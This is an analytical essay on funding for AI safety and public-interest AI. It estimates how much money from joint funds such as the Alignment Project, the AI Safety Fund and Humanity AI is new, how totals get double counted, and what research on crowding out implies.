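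Venture capital raises a similar problem. AISI says that for-profit applicants may get an investment in exchange for a share of the company. Unlike a grant, this is money the investor hopes to get back. It may still be new money for alignment research if nobody else would have backed the company. But counting £1 million of equity and £1 million of grants as £2 million of funding hides a large difference in what each cost its funder.

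### What did OpenAI's grant add?

OpenAI makes an unusually direct claim that its contribution is additional. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money creates no new selection process and "increases the number of already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund can support in the current round.

The timing supports this. Shortlisted applicants had to submit full proposals by 15 October 2025, and the government was still describing a £15 million consortium on 17 December. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. At an average of £450,000 per project (£27 million divided by 60), the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and OpenAI's £5.6 million for about 12 more. These numbers are rough because the average may include credits, but it seems likely that good proposals were waiting for funding and that OpenAI's money paid for some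 of them.

That answer covers only the recipients. For AI safety as a whole, the answer depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the $7.5 million, which OpenAI doesn't say. If the money came from general revenue, all of it was new to the field. If it came out of a fixed budget for alignment, the grant only moved money from OpenAI's own researchers to independent ones, and the additionality rate for alignment research would be zero. That shift could still be an improvement, since OpenAI argues that outsiders are better placed to explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans.

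What the partners have published is consistent with anywhere from 21% to 98% of the fund being new money. If OpenAI's grant was the only money that AI safety wouldn't have had anyway, the new share is £5.6 million of £27 million, or 21%. If the whole launch total would have gone to AI safety anyway and the whole £12 million increase was new, the share is 44%. If everything except Canada's C$1 million was new, it's 98%. A share between the extremes seems more likely than either one, because some partners had existing safety programmes to draw on, while the announcements mention no comparable alignment grants from others, such as Microsoft and the Australian government. But this is a guess about how more than a dozen organisations behaved, and one fact about the UK government's budget could overturn it.

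Even a middling additionality rate would add significantly to the funding for alignment research at the time. Transformer, an AI publication funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The £12 million increase alone is about $16 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is not on the partner list, so the members' additionality rate doesn't count any change in its grants to the same researchers.

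The £12 million enlarged the first round, and no second round has followed. In February 2026 AISI and the government said one would open that summer, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants the same date. AISI has since written in *The Alignment Project* that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. If partners had already planned to spend some of the £27 million on alignment in 2026 and 2027, and simply spent it early, the rate over three years is lower than the rate for one. The rate doesn't fall if the one-off fund used money that would otherwise have gone unspent.

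### The AI Safety Fund

The Alignment Project works mostly like aligned grantmaking with a shared application form. Recipients sign agreements with one or more of the funders, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. The AI Safety Fund is much closer to a true pool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched it in October 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as "$10 million+" and lists eight contributors: those four companies, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

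The Forum doesn't publish how much each contributor gave. Suppose each gave $1.25 million of a $10 million total. If the companies' money was all new to AI safety and the four philanthropic contributors took theirs from other AI safety grants, 50% of the total would be new to AI safety. But McGovern and Packard aren't mainly AI safety funders, so their $2.5 million could easily have come from other causes. That would raise the share to 75%, but moving the money would add nothing to total giving. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, already had large AI safety programmes from which they could move the money.

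Much of the companies' contributions is probably new money, since without the fund they could have spent it on products. However, the fund pays for things that AI developers need, including tests of whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks. If a company would otherwise have commissioned such a test, the fund saves it money, so its contribution is not entirely new. The risk of replacing company spending seems greater for the fund's remaining money, which the Forum plans to spend on narrow projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks". The Forum has also managed the fund itself since the original administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

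Spending has been slow. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees, selected from over 100 proposals. The Forum had asked for those proposals in late 2024, about a year earlier. The announcement gives no total for the fund's first round of grants. If the fund started with exactly $10 million, then the first round's grants, running costs and any unspent money add up to less than $5 million.

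An additionality rate doesn't measure this kind of delay. Money that a contributor paid in 2023 may be completely new and still have done nothing for AI safety until a researcher received it in 2025. If the contributor would otherwise have given half as much directly to a research group in early 2024, the group's supporters might reasonably prefer the smaller, earlier grant.

Some recipients also had other links to the contributors. Schmidt Sciences and SFF, Tallinn's main funding channel, were already among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, one of the 11 grantees. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn could therefore have reduced their direct support when FAR.AI received a grant from the pool. There's no sign that they did, and the grant was for a specific project on language models, but an estimate of the fund's effect on FAR.AI's budget would have to account for those direct grants.

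### Humanity AI

Humanity AI, the coalition of ten US foundations that promised $500 million over five years, has a very broad purpose, which affects the calculation of how much of that total is new money. The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement lists five areas, and members commit to making grants in at least one of them: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The security area alone ranges from national security to driverless cars and automated credit decisions.

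A coalition's broad purpose makes it easier for funders to count existing grants towards its total. Suppose a foundation has given $3 million a year to investigative journalism, and half of the reporters it supports now cover AI. It could honestly count $1.5 million towards an AI coalition without changing any grants. An analyst who looked up the foundation's earlier "AI" grants might find none, set the baseline at zero and conclude that all $1.5 million was new. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to apply the coalition's definition of AI work to the old grants too.

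By May 2026, Humanity AI's pooled fund had announced just over $18 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organisations and $3 million for a project on public participation in AI, led by the research institute Data & Society with the Digital Public Library of America. Another $10 million was for an open call that summer. That $18 million is 3.6% of the $500 million. The MacArthur Foundation separately counted $10 million of its own aligned grants, which brings the traceable total to about $28 million, or 5.6%.

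The 3.6% figure is the share of the headline total that the coalition had channelled through its shared account by that date. It doesn't measure additionality, because payments into a pool can replace other grants and direct grants can be new money. A total of $28 million after roughly seven months also doesn't prove that the coalition is behind schedule, because other members may have made aligned grants that these two announcements don't include.

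To calculate the rate, we have to estimate what the ten foundations would have given to the same five areas of AI work without the fund. If they gave a combined $40 million a year before the launch and would have continued at that level, $200 million of the $500 million is baseline, and the rate is (500 − 200) ÷ 500, or 60%. This assumes that the $500 million includes everything the members give to AI work over the five years.

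The $40 million is invented, and the result is quite sensitive to it. The result is even more sensitive to growth in AI giving, because AI has become so prominent that most foundations would probably have increased their giving without a coalition.

| What members would have given without Humanity AI | Five-year baseline | Additionality rate |
|---|---|---|
| $40M a year | $200M | 60% |
| $60M a year | $300M | 40% |
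| $100M a year | $500M | 0% |
| $40M in the year before launch, then growing by 20% a year | $357M | 29% |
| $40M in the year before launch, then growing by 32% a year | $496M | 1% |

There is some evidence of such growth. In the same announcement, MacArthur said it was hiring a director for AI Opportunity, its own new programme on the economy and the workforce. That programme might exist because of Humanity AI, or MacArthur might have joined Humanity AI because it had already decided to give more to AI. Crediting Humanity AI with all the growth in MacArthur's AI giving assumes the first explanation.

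A researcher could build a baseline from public tax returns, in which US private foundations list their grants. This would mean collecting the members' grants for, say, the three years before October 2025, classifying them by Humanity AI's five areas, and projecting them forward under several growth rates. Some of the same foundations had made earlier joint pledges on AI, and those grants belong in the baseline too. The classification would involve many judgement calls, so it would be best for two people to do it separately and compare their results. The members could build the baseline faster and add information that isn't public, such as the AI budgets their boards had approved before the coalition formed.

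The promise is also small compared with the members' resources. Humanity AI's $500 million from ten foundations over five years averages $10 million per foundation per year. Ford reports an endowment of $16 billion, and US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets annually, which for Ford is about $800 million. An equal share of Humanity AI would be little more than 1% of that payout. Ford could cover it with new AI grants or by reclassifying a very small part of its existing work, and its total payout would look the same from outside. The share of the promised money that is new to charity overall is likely to be well below the share that is new to AI work, because a foundation that plans to pay out close to the legal minimum has to cut something else to give more to AI.

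### Can a fund be worthwhile if it adds no money?

Suppose the members of a joint fund would have spent an amount *B* without it, on grants that do *q*₀ of good per pound. They now spend the same *B* through the fund, on grants that do *q*₁. The additionality rate is zero, but the fund has produced a gain of

*B*(*q*₁ − *q*₀).

If the Alignment Project added no money but its £27 million went to projects 10% better than its partners would have picked alone, that would be worth as much as an extra £2.7 million spent on the partners' own picks. Conversely, a fund that raised its members' spending by 10% but made their grants 10% worse would leave the cause slightly worse off, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. The cost of running the fund also reduces any gain. Humanity AI, for example, planned to hire an executive director and a small staff.

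There are good reasons to expect that pooling money in the Alignment Project led to somewhat better choices about what to fund. A partner without alignment experts could rely on AISI, whose researchers spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals before an independent panel assessed them. OpenAI said it valued this expert review. It also decided not to influence the selection, which may have protected projects that an AI company wouldn't have chosen.

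Funders who choose grants together may also make the same mistakes. A researcher whom one foundation misjudges can normally apply to another, but a rejection by a joint panel may rule out several funders at once. AISI partly avoided this by letting each funder score applications separately, though this made the process less joint.

To test whether joint selection improves grants, each partner could list the applications it would fund alone before seeing anyone else's opinion. Reviewers who didn't know which list a project came from could later compare the results of projects that were only on a partner's list with those that were only on the final one. This would require following projects that the fund rejected, some of which will have found money elsewhere while others will never have started. With only 60 grants, the comparison would also be noisy, so it might detect a large improvement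 but not one of 10%.

A joint fund can reduce work for applicants, because one application to the Alignment Project can reach several funders. The first stage asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the plan and 200 on the budget, and only the 101 shortlisted applicants had to write a full proposal. If the first stage took each applicant two days and the full proposal ten, 800 applicants would have spent about 2,600 working days. If they would otherwise have made the same applications to three funders separately, the joint process saved them about 5,200 days. At £300 a day, that's about £1.6 million, or 6% of the fund.

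But the saving exists only if applicants would have made those other applications. Many of the 800 came from fields that had little to do with alignment, and AISI wanted to attract such people. If most of them would not have applied to anyone, the fund created up to 2,600 days of work, and more than nine in ten applicants received no grant. Some would have gained useful ideas or contacts from applying, but that is a separate benefit from saving work.

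A joint fund can also give charities one more funder to deal with. The AI Now Institute received $2 million from MacArthur and $500,000 from Humanity AI's pool. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists, received $1 million from MacArthur and $500,000 from the pool. If each sum came with its own application and reports, these groups have more paperwork than they would with one larger grant. A fairly cheap survey of applicants could settle this by recording how many hours they spent on paperwork and where else they would have applied. Funders could also check whether applications to their separate programmes fell after the joint fund opened.

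The Alignment Project gained six partners and £12 million within seven months, which is the best evidence from these three funds that a joint fund can attract money. OpenAI explained its contribution by citing the existing coalition, a grant process "already in motion" and a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed. These plausibly attract donors because one who joins at that stage avoids having to hire staff and find projects, and can see roughly what its money will buy. Founding members who merely relabelled their own spending could therefore still bring in new money from others.

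The AI Safety Fund has been much less successful at attracting more donors, at least in public. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, lists the same eight contributors and "$10 million+" as the Forum's December 2025 announcement. The Forum may not have been looking for more donors, particularly while the fund's administrator was closing. Still, the comparison suggests that a joint fund isn't enough by itself to attract other donors, and that having good proposals ready to fund may matter more.

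Later arrivals don't prove that the fund attracted new money, either. Interest in AI safety was growing quickly in 2025 and 2026, and a company that joined the Alignment Project in February might otherwise have funded alignment research some other way. The best evidence would be each new partner's spending on outside safety research for a few years before and after it joined, and any records of the alternatives it considered. AISI could also compare the new partners with organisations that it approached but that declined to join. If those organisations increased their alignment grants just as fast, the fund probably deserves little credit for the £12 million.

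## How does the same money come to be counted more than once?

Two funders can each publish an accurate total, but adding the totals together may count some of the same money twice. For example, Jaan Tallinn donated to the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), BERI granted it about $2 million of Tallinn's money in 2019. If Tallinn, BERI and SFF each reported giving $2 million, the reports would add up to $6 million, although the charities SFF funded with this money could have received at most $2 million.

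Counting the same money more than once is a separate problem from additionality. Even if Tallinn's $2 million had been entirely new to AI safety, $6 million would still be the wrong total.

### Regrants, advised gifts and shared announcements

BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, also makes small grants. Manifund reports that Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 to cover three years, and that BlueDot had made about $9.1 million of grants in 2026 by 1 November. Only the part of Coefficient's money that BlueDot regrants can be counted twice. Subtracting the full $25.6 million would remove too much, because BlueDot also spends money on its courses and staff. Coefficient's grant belongs in its 2025 total and almost all of BlueDot's regrants belong in 2026, so adding the two years together can count the same money twice even if neither year's total does.

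Advised gifts can also be counted twice, because an adviser may report the money it directed and the donor may report the same money as its own giving. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund" that helps donors decide where to give, had a 2024 total of $41 million. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported $51 million of grants from his own donations that year. Tallinn was SFF's main funder, so the combined total is probably much closer to $51 million than to $92 million.

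The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also included another programme's grants in its own total. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the second round of 2023 at $21.29 million, but $9.62 million of that was organised by Lightspeed Grants and included at Tallinn's request. SFF disclosed this clearly, but someone who took only the headline figure and added Lightspeed's grants to it would count the $9.62 million twice.

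Tallinn's overview counts "endpoint grants", presumably meaning grants to the organisations that do the work, and lists $2 million of overhead and software costs separately. Counting only endpoint grants would be a good rule for the whole field, but it requires lists of individual grants. *Announcing Trace*, the launch post for Manifund's database of AI safety funding, explains that the database includes rough estimates because guesses seemed more helpful than nothing. Trace estimates that AISTOF has given $47 million since it began, but itemises only 9% of that, so an outsider can't check whether other funders also count the remaining 91%.

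Joint funds make double counting worse when every member announces the full amount. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org together offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. A database that entered $10 million under each of the five names would show $50 million. The £27 million that UK AISI announced for the Alignment Project includes money from AISTOF, so adding it to AISTOF's own total counts that contribution twice. Recipients' announcements also overlap with funders' totals. The $30 million in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* consists of commitments that Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and others can also report.

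### Pledges, annual spending and payments

The same pledge can be announced several times as the money moves towards its recipients. Humanity AI promised $500 million. The MacArthur Foundation then announced $10 million of aligned grants, and the Ford Foundation announced more than $18 million from the pooled fund. Both later sums are part of the original $500 million, so adding all three to get more than $528 million would count the grants twice. Ford's announcement also promised a $10 million open call, and that money can be announced again when Humanity AI names the winners.

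Pledges and payments can also differ greatly at any one time. According to Manifund, Inside Philanthropy reported in September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. These figures presumably describe much the same money at three stages. The Foundation looks about four times larger if an analyst counts commitments rather than payments.

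Some pledges are never paid. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that this money does not seem to have materialised, and the fund's website no longer gives the figure. A tally based on announcements would still include the pledge.

Multi-year commitments look too large when compared with annual budgets. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. The commitment covers five years, so it averages $50 million a year, which is a twentieth of Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 rather than a quarter. An analyst can also count part of a multi-year grant twice. Coefficient has committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. If the analyst records all $70 million in the first year and then adds a $35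 million payment in the second, the total comes to $105 million.

### Did Humanity AI re-announce the $200 million of 2023?

On 1 November 2023, ten US foundations and Vice President Kamala Harris announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Their announcements differed on whether the foundations had already spent the money. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) described it as "committed". The foundations' joint statement, MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, used "contributing". Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said the members "collectively have $200 million invested in this field". But Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) described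 the investment as still to come, from a coalition formed "to invest $200 million".

The press mostly described the $200 million as future spending. The NonProfit Times' *10 Philanthropies Pledge $200M To AI Public Interest Initiative* called it a pledge. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) opens with a coalition that "will invest at least $200 million", but later reports that the foundations had invested $200 million so far and hadn't said how much more they would give.

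The funders were probably already spending at least part of the $200 million. The joint statement gave examples of "ongoing work", and Mozilla named three existing projects that it would continue to run. If all of the money was past spending, anyone who read it as a new pledge overstated new funding by $200 million.

Humanity AI followed in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists ten founders, including six members of the 2023 group: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. The other four founders, Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel, were new. Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society and Wallace Global Fund had been in the 2023 group but weren't founders of Humanity AI. Both initiatives cover democracy and workers.

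None of these documents shows that the same money is in both totals. MacArthur promises "new investments" in its announcement but doesn't mention the 2023 sum. If the foundations had spent all of the $200 million by November 2023, none of it can be in Humanity AI's $500 million, although it would be useful evidence of what the members gave beforehand. If it was instead a five-year promise, divided equally among the ten foundations and spread evenly, the six shared members would owe $24 million a year. The two initiatives would then overlap for about three years, and up to $72 million could count towards both. The members could settle the question by publishing their AI grants and marking which initiative each one belongs to.

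### How much double counting is in the 2026 totals?

The November edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists expected 2026 giving for 13 funders, totaling $1.852 billion. Manifund warns that some funding may appear in more than one row, but thinks this shouldn't substantially change the overall picture.

Lightcone Commons shows why double counting is hard to correct. The tentative list of first-round funders in *Lightcone Commons* totals about $24.3 million. About $17 million of that was to come from Tallinn ($10 million), Moskovitz ($5 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund, or LTFF ($2 million), a small regranting fund that closed in August 2026. Money from all three also appears in other rows of the bulletin, but subtracting the whole $17 million isn't necessarily right.

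SFF's $64 million covers only its main round, so Tallinn's $10 million for Lightcone is separate money from the same donor. The LTFF's $2 million, however, does seem to be counted twice. The $4 million listed for its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, apparently starts with the LTFF's last $3.7 million, most of which was being distributed through Lightcone.

Moskovitz's $5 million is counted twice only if Coefficient's $1 billion includes it, and the same is true of the $29 million he is giving through SFF. SFF and Lightcone both name Moskovitz, not Coefficient, as the donor. This is weak evidence that the money is separate from Coefficient's $1 billion, but no source states this directly.

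| Money | Rows that may both include it | Fairly clear overlap | Possible further overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF money spent through Lightcone | Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone | $2M | – |
| AISTOF's grants through Manifund, to 1 November | AISTOF, Manifund | $2.8M | – |
| BlueDot's grants, if Coefficient paid for them in 2026 | Coefficient, BlueDot | – | Up to $11M |
| Moskovitz's money in SFF's main round | Coefficient, SFF | – | Up to $29M |
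| Moskovitz's money in Lightcone's first round | Coefficient, Lightcone | – | Up to $5M |
| Total | | $4.8M | Up to $45M |

Subtracting only the fairly clear overlaps leaves a net total of about $1.847 billion. Subtracting everything in the table leaves about $1.802 billion, which is 2.7% below the gross figure. So Manifund's judgement looks right for the measurable overlaps.

The true net total could still be lower. Lightcone's forecast has risen by about $21 million since the tentative list, and its site no longer gives an amount for Moskovitz. If he supplied all of the increase and Coefficient's figure included it, the net total would fall to about $1.78 billion. Longview is a larger unknown, because most of its expected $200 million is other people's money. If a quarter of the $200 million also went through funders with their own rows, the overlap would grow by another $50 million, as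 much as everything in the table.

What counts as AI safety funding probably affects the total more than double counting does. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI. If a tenth of it went to other risks, the AI safety total would fall by $100 million, about twice the overlaps in the table. The bulletin's total also leaves out governments and some smaller funders, such as FLI, which gave about $7 million in 2025.

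Listing thirteen rows also makes the field look more diverse than it is. Tallinn and Moskovitz, the only funders of SFF's main round, were also the two largest named donors on Lightcone's list. A commenter on Lightcone's launch post thought it would be "very weird" for a Coefficient grant to count as a match for money that Moskovitz gives through Lightcone. Each payment may be real and separate, but a group that lists both as support from independent funders overstates how many independent funders it has.

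### Who gets the credit when a project needs two funders?

Funders can also double count credit, even if their accounts are accurate. Suppose two funders each pay $5 million towards a $10 million project that would fail if either withdrew. Each can truthfully claim that a $10 million project exists because of its grant, so together they can claim credit for $20 million.

Milder versions of such claims are common. Halcyon Futures, which helps start AI safety organisations, reports $500 million in follow-on funding. The people who provided that money can also report it as their own giving or investment, so the same dollars can be counted twice even if both reports are accurate.

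*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent. The $20 million comes from that definition. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, which is the same average over orders of arrival that gave each of the two farmers half the credit, but admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship".

Write *v*(A) for the value of what A would achieve alone, and *v*(A, B) for what the two achieve together. With two funders, A's share is

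½ × *v*(A) + ½ × [*v*(A, B) − *v*(B)]

In the example, neither funder achieves anything alone, so *v*(A) and *v*(B) are both zero and *v*(A, B) is $10 million. A's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10, or $5 million, and so is B's. The shares add up to the value of the project, as Shapley values always do.

The Shapley value measures how much the project depended on each funder rather than how much each one spent, so it matches their payments only by coincidence. If A had paid $8 million and B $2 million, and the project still needed both, each would get $5 million of credit.

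*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism*, a post that builds on Sempere's, calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. The main objection is that a share of the credit doesn't tell a funder what its next grant will change. Compare the project that needs both funders with one that either would have paid for in full:

| Situation | Counterfactual credit for each | Sum | Shapley credit for each | Sum |
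|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project needs both funders | $10M | $20M | $5M | $10M |
| Either funder would have paid for everything | $0 | $0 | $5M | $10M |

In the second row, as with Alice and Bob, neither gift changes the charity's budget. The Shapley credit is the same in both rows, so funders can't use it to tell whether their own gift changes the budget, which is what they most need to know. The counterfactual figures do show this, though they work poorly as accounts because they add up to $20 million in the first row and zero in the second.

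A funder that tried to maximise its Shapley credit could therefore make bad choices. Suppose the joint project does 10 units of good if both funders pay and none otherwise, and B could instead use its $5 million to fund another project alone that does 7 units. If A has already paid and can't recover its money, B should join, because the total is then 10 units instead of 7. But B would get 5 units of credit for joining and 7 for funding the other project.

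The Shapley value does better if A hasn't paid yet and has a 7-unit project of its own. Together the funders do 10 units of good, and apart they do 14. If each takes credit for all 10 units of the joint project, both will prefer it to their 7-unit alternatives. A Shapley credit of 5 each would lead both to choose their own projects, which is the better result. But B could reach the same decision by asking what A would do with its money if B withdrew. Answering that question leads to the right decision in both versions of the example, and anyone estimating additionality has to answer it too.

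Shapley values also require rapidly more information as a coalition grows. For Humanity AI's ten founders, someone would have to estimate what each of the 1,023 possible combinations of members would have achieved. If the aim is only to stop reported totals from adding up to more than was spent, it's much easier for each member to report what it paid.

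## Does joint giving displace what funders would have given alone?

To find out how much a joint fund displaces separate grants by its members or by outside funders, researchers have to estimate what those funders would have given without it.

### How can anyone measure displacement?

The cheapest method is to ask donors what they would otherwise have done. Its main weakness is that they may not know, or may have a reason to distort the answer. A foundation might say that joining changed its plans if it wants its coalition to look successful, or that it would have given the money anyway if it wants to look generous.

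The results also depend heavily on how a survey words the question and how the analyst treats the answers. Open Philanthropy's *Reflecting on our recent effective giving* describes a funding round that drew 40 applications from organisations that steer donors towards especially cost-effective charities. The applicants used a wide range of methods to estimate how much of the money they moved was additional.

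*Rethink Priorities Webinar* (Rethink Priorities, 2026) summarises a study that tries to make such estimates comparable. Twenty-two of these organisations, from more than ten countries, voluntarily shared data from 2022 to 2026, and the economist Samara Mendez recalculated their estimates on a common basis. Among organisations with roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the apparent difference between estimates came from method rather than from the donors. If the 60% applied to two organisations that reported 80% and 50% of their money as additional, the real gap between them would be 12 percentage points instead of 30.

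The study also challenges the common assumption that donors from the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, would have given anyway. This matters because many AI safety donors have ties to that community. But the study covers ordinary donors, who may answer quite differently from a foundation with a board and a written budget.

When one member provides most of a joint fund's money, the estimate of how much giving is new can depend heavily on whether the analyst counts members or dollars. Suppose nine members give $1 million each, all of it new to AI safety, and a tenth gives $41 million that it would have spent on AI safety anyway. Then 90% of the members added new money, but only 18% of the $50 million is new.

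A second method compares members' giving before and after the fund's launch with that of similar funders who didn't join. Suppose members' AI safety grants rise from $50 million to $80 million a year while non-members' rise 30%, from $40 million to $52 million. At the same growth rate, members would have reached $65 million without the fund, so the analyst attributes $15 million of the $30 million increase to the fund.

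The main problem with this comparison is that funders who have already decided to expand their AI work are more likely to join, as may have happened with MacArthur, which makes the fund look better than it is. Because the field is small, non-members may also react to the fund. Suppose non-members would have reached $56 million, but cut $4 million because the fund paid for projects they had planned to support. Without the fund, they would have grown by 40%. At that rate, the members would have reached $70 million on their own, so the fund led them to add only $10 million. After subtracting the non-members' cut, the fund added $6 million, less than half of the first estimate. Also, no non-member is similar enough to Coefficient Giving to compare with it.

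The most convincing studies use an event that changes one donor's gift for reasons unrelated to the recipients. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, for example, AI safety groups lost grants through no fault of their own. A researcher could check whether other funders then gave more to those groups than to similar groups that had never relied on FTX. But such events are rare and seldom change only one thing. In this case, other donors might have become wary of anyone with links to FTX, and the fall in technology shares that year reduced some of their wealth.

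A funder can also follow the projects it turns down. GiveWell has occasionally checked how often programmes it declined to fund got money elsewhere. AISI could do the same with the 41 proposals it shortlisted for the Alignment Project but didn't fund. If ten of them got money from someone else within a year, this would suggest that other funders would also have paid for about a quarter of the 60 winners. The true share would probably be higher, because the winners were presumably stronger proposals.

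### How GiveWell adjusts for other funders

GiveWell has included this kind of estimate in its cost-effectiveness calculations for years. In its early years, it counted all of a programme's costs equally, whoever paid them. For the deworming charity SCI, for example, it counted the cost of drugs even when a company had donated them. According to GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), this seemed the simplest approach and the least prone to error or manipulation. GiveWell later began adjusting for funging, which lowers the value of a grant, and for leverage, which raises it by bringing in money from others.

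Let *p* be the chance that another funder would have paid for a programme, and *v* the value of that funder's next-best use of the money as a share of the programme's own value. A dollar from GiveWell is then worth

(1 − *p*) + *pv*

This is the earlier calculation for funder B's gift, with a probability in place of a known share. For the malaria programme, *p* is 20% in Sokoto and 65% in Togo. GiveWell estimated that money displaced from the Global Fund, a large international health funder, would do about 14% as much good as the programme. A dollar is therefore worth about 83 cents in Sokoto (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.14) and about 44 cents in Togo (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14).

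If Sokoto and Togo differed only in these adjustments, the programme's value would fall from 30 times that of cash transfers in Sokoto to about 16 times in Togo. GiveWell's figure for Togo is 11 times, so funging seems to explain much of the difference but not all of it.

Leverage is the opposite effect, in which one funder's grant draws in contributions from others. GiveWell gives the invented example of a $20 million deworming programme. If GiveWell pays $17 million, a drug company donates medicine worth the other $3 million, so each GiveWell dollar brings in about 18 cents. GiveWell can count all 18 cents only if the medicine would otherwise have gone unused. If the company would have donated it to a programme half as good, the gain is about 9 cents.

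Ben Millwood raised this issue in a comment on GiveWell's post, and also suggested that a funder that works only on malaria might have a next-best project nearly as good as the one GiveWell paid for. GiveWell replied that it does estimate the value of displaced money. It valued an extra dollar at the Global Fund at about 4.5 times the value of cash, and an extra dollar at Gavi, a vaccine fund, at about twice the value of cash. The Gavi figure was lower because Gavi had been so successful at raising money.

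Millwood's point matters for AI safety because a funder that saves money may well spend it on another AI safety project. If that project is 80% as good as the original, a dollar given with a 65% chance of displacement is still worth 87 cents (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.80).

Choosing *p* is harder than doing the arithmetic. GiveWell publishes ranges around its best guesses and lists funging as a major uncertainty for the malaria programme, even though it can draw on conversations with government officials and other malaria funders.

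### Private gifts and government grants

Crowding out happens when some donors' giving causes others to give less, and crowding in happens when it causes them to give more. Most of the research asks how private donors respond when a government supports the same charities. *Government support and charitable donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of many studies and found that about two-thirds of estimates pointed to crowding out and a third to crowding in. On average, an extra dollar of government support reduced private giving by 64 cents in experiments, but was associated with 6 cents more private giving in studies of real-world data.

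The experimenter typically gives participants a small sum, takes back part of it as a "tax" for a shared pot, and lets them decide how much of the rest to add. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, give a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents for the average reduction, so the laboratory result is fairly consistent. They explain that it might not hold elsewhere because participants belong to a small group and know exactly how much the tax contributed, while ordinary donors know very little about a charity's government income. They also doubt that it's useful to look for a single crowding-out effect. A more recent review, IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, finds little evidence that government spending crowds out donations.

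However, crowding out is easy to miss in real-world data. After a hurricane, governments and private donors both give more to relief charities, so the two kinds of giving rise together even if each government dollar discourages some private gifts. In 1998, Abigail Payne tried to remove this bias by using changes in government payments to individuals in each US state, which correlate with grants to charities but depend less on any one charity's popularity. This raised her estimate of crowding out from around zero to about 50%. The meta-analysis's average of 6 cents of crowding in is therefore probably too optimistic.

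Charities themselves may cause much of the crowding out. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) used 1985–2002 tax returns from 8,062 US charities, mostly in social services. The table shows its estimate of what happened when a charity received another $1,000 from the government.

| Effect of a $1,000 government grant | Change |
|---|---|
| Donors' direct response to the grant | +$45 |
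| Donations lost because the charity cut its fundraising | −$772 |
| Total change in donations | −$727 |
| Saving on fundraising | +$137 |
| Charity's net gain, including the grant | +$410 |

Donors hardly reacted to the grants, but charities did less fundraising. A charity that had kept up its fundraising would have kept its donations and gained another $45. When the researchers excluded some groups of charities, donors' own reactions explained up to 30% of the crowding out. The $727 is also a loss to one charity, and some of it may have gone to other charities that were still fundraising.

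For AI safety, the more relevant result comes from Canada, where charities report gifts from individuals separately from gifts by foundations and other charities. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, followed more than 13,000 social welfare and community charities for up to 15 years. Donations fell by 83 to 98 cents for each dollar of government grants, again mostly because charities did less fundraising. But direct gifts from individuals rose in response to a grant, while gifts from foundations and other charities fell. That fall made up about a third of the total crowding out.

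Andreoni and Payne's explanation is that individuals who know little about a charity take a government grant as a sign of quality, while a foundation has already examined the charity and mainly learns from the grant that its own money matters less. They didn't test this directly, and foundations differ from individuals in other ways, but the explanation fits the results well. They describe the drop in foundation giving as a potential loss to the charitable sector, but it's only a loss if the foundations kept the money instead of giving it to other charities.

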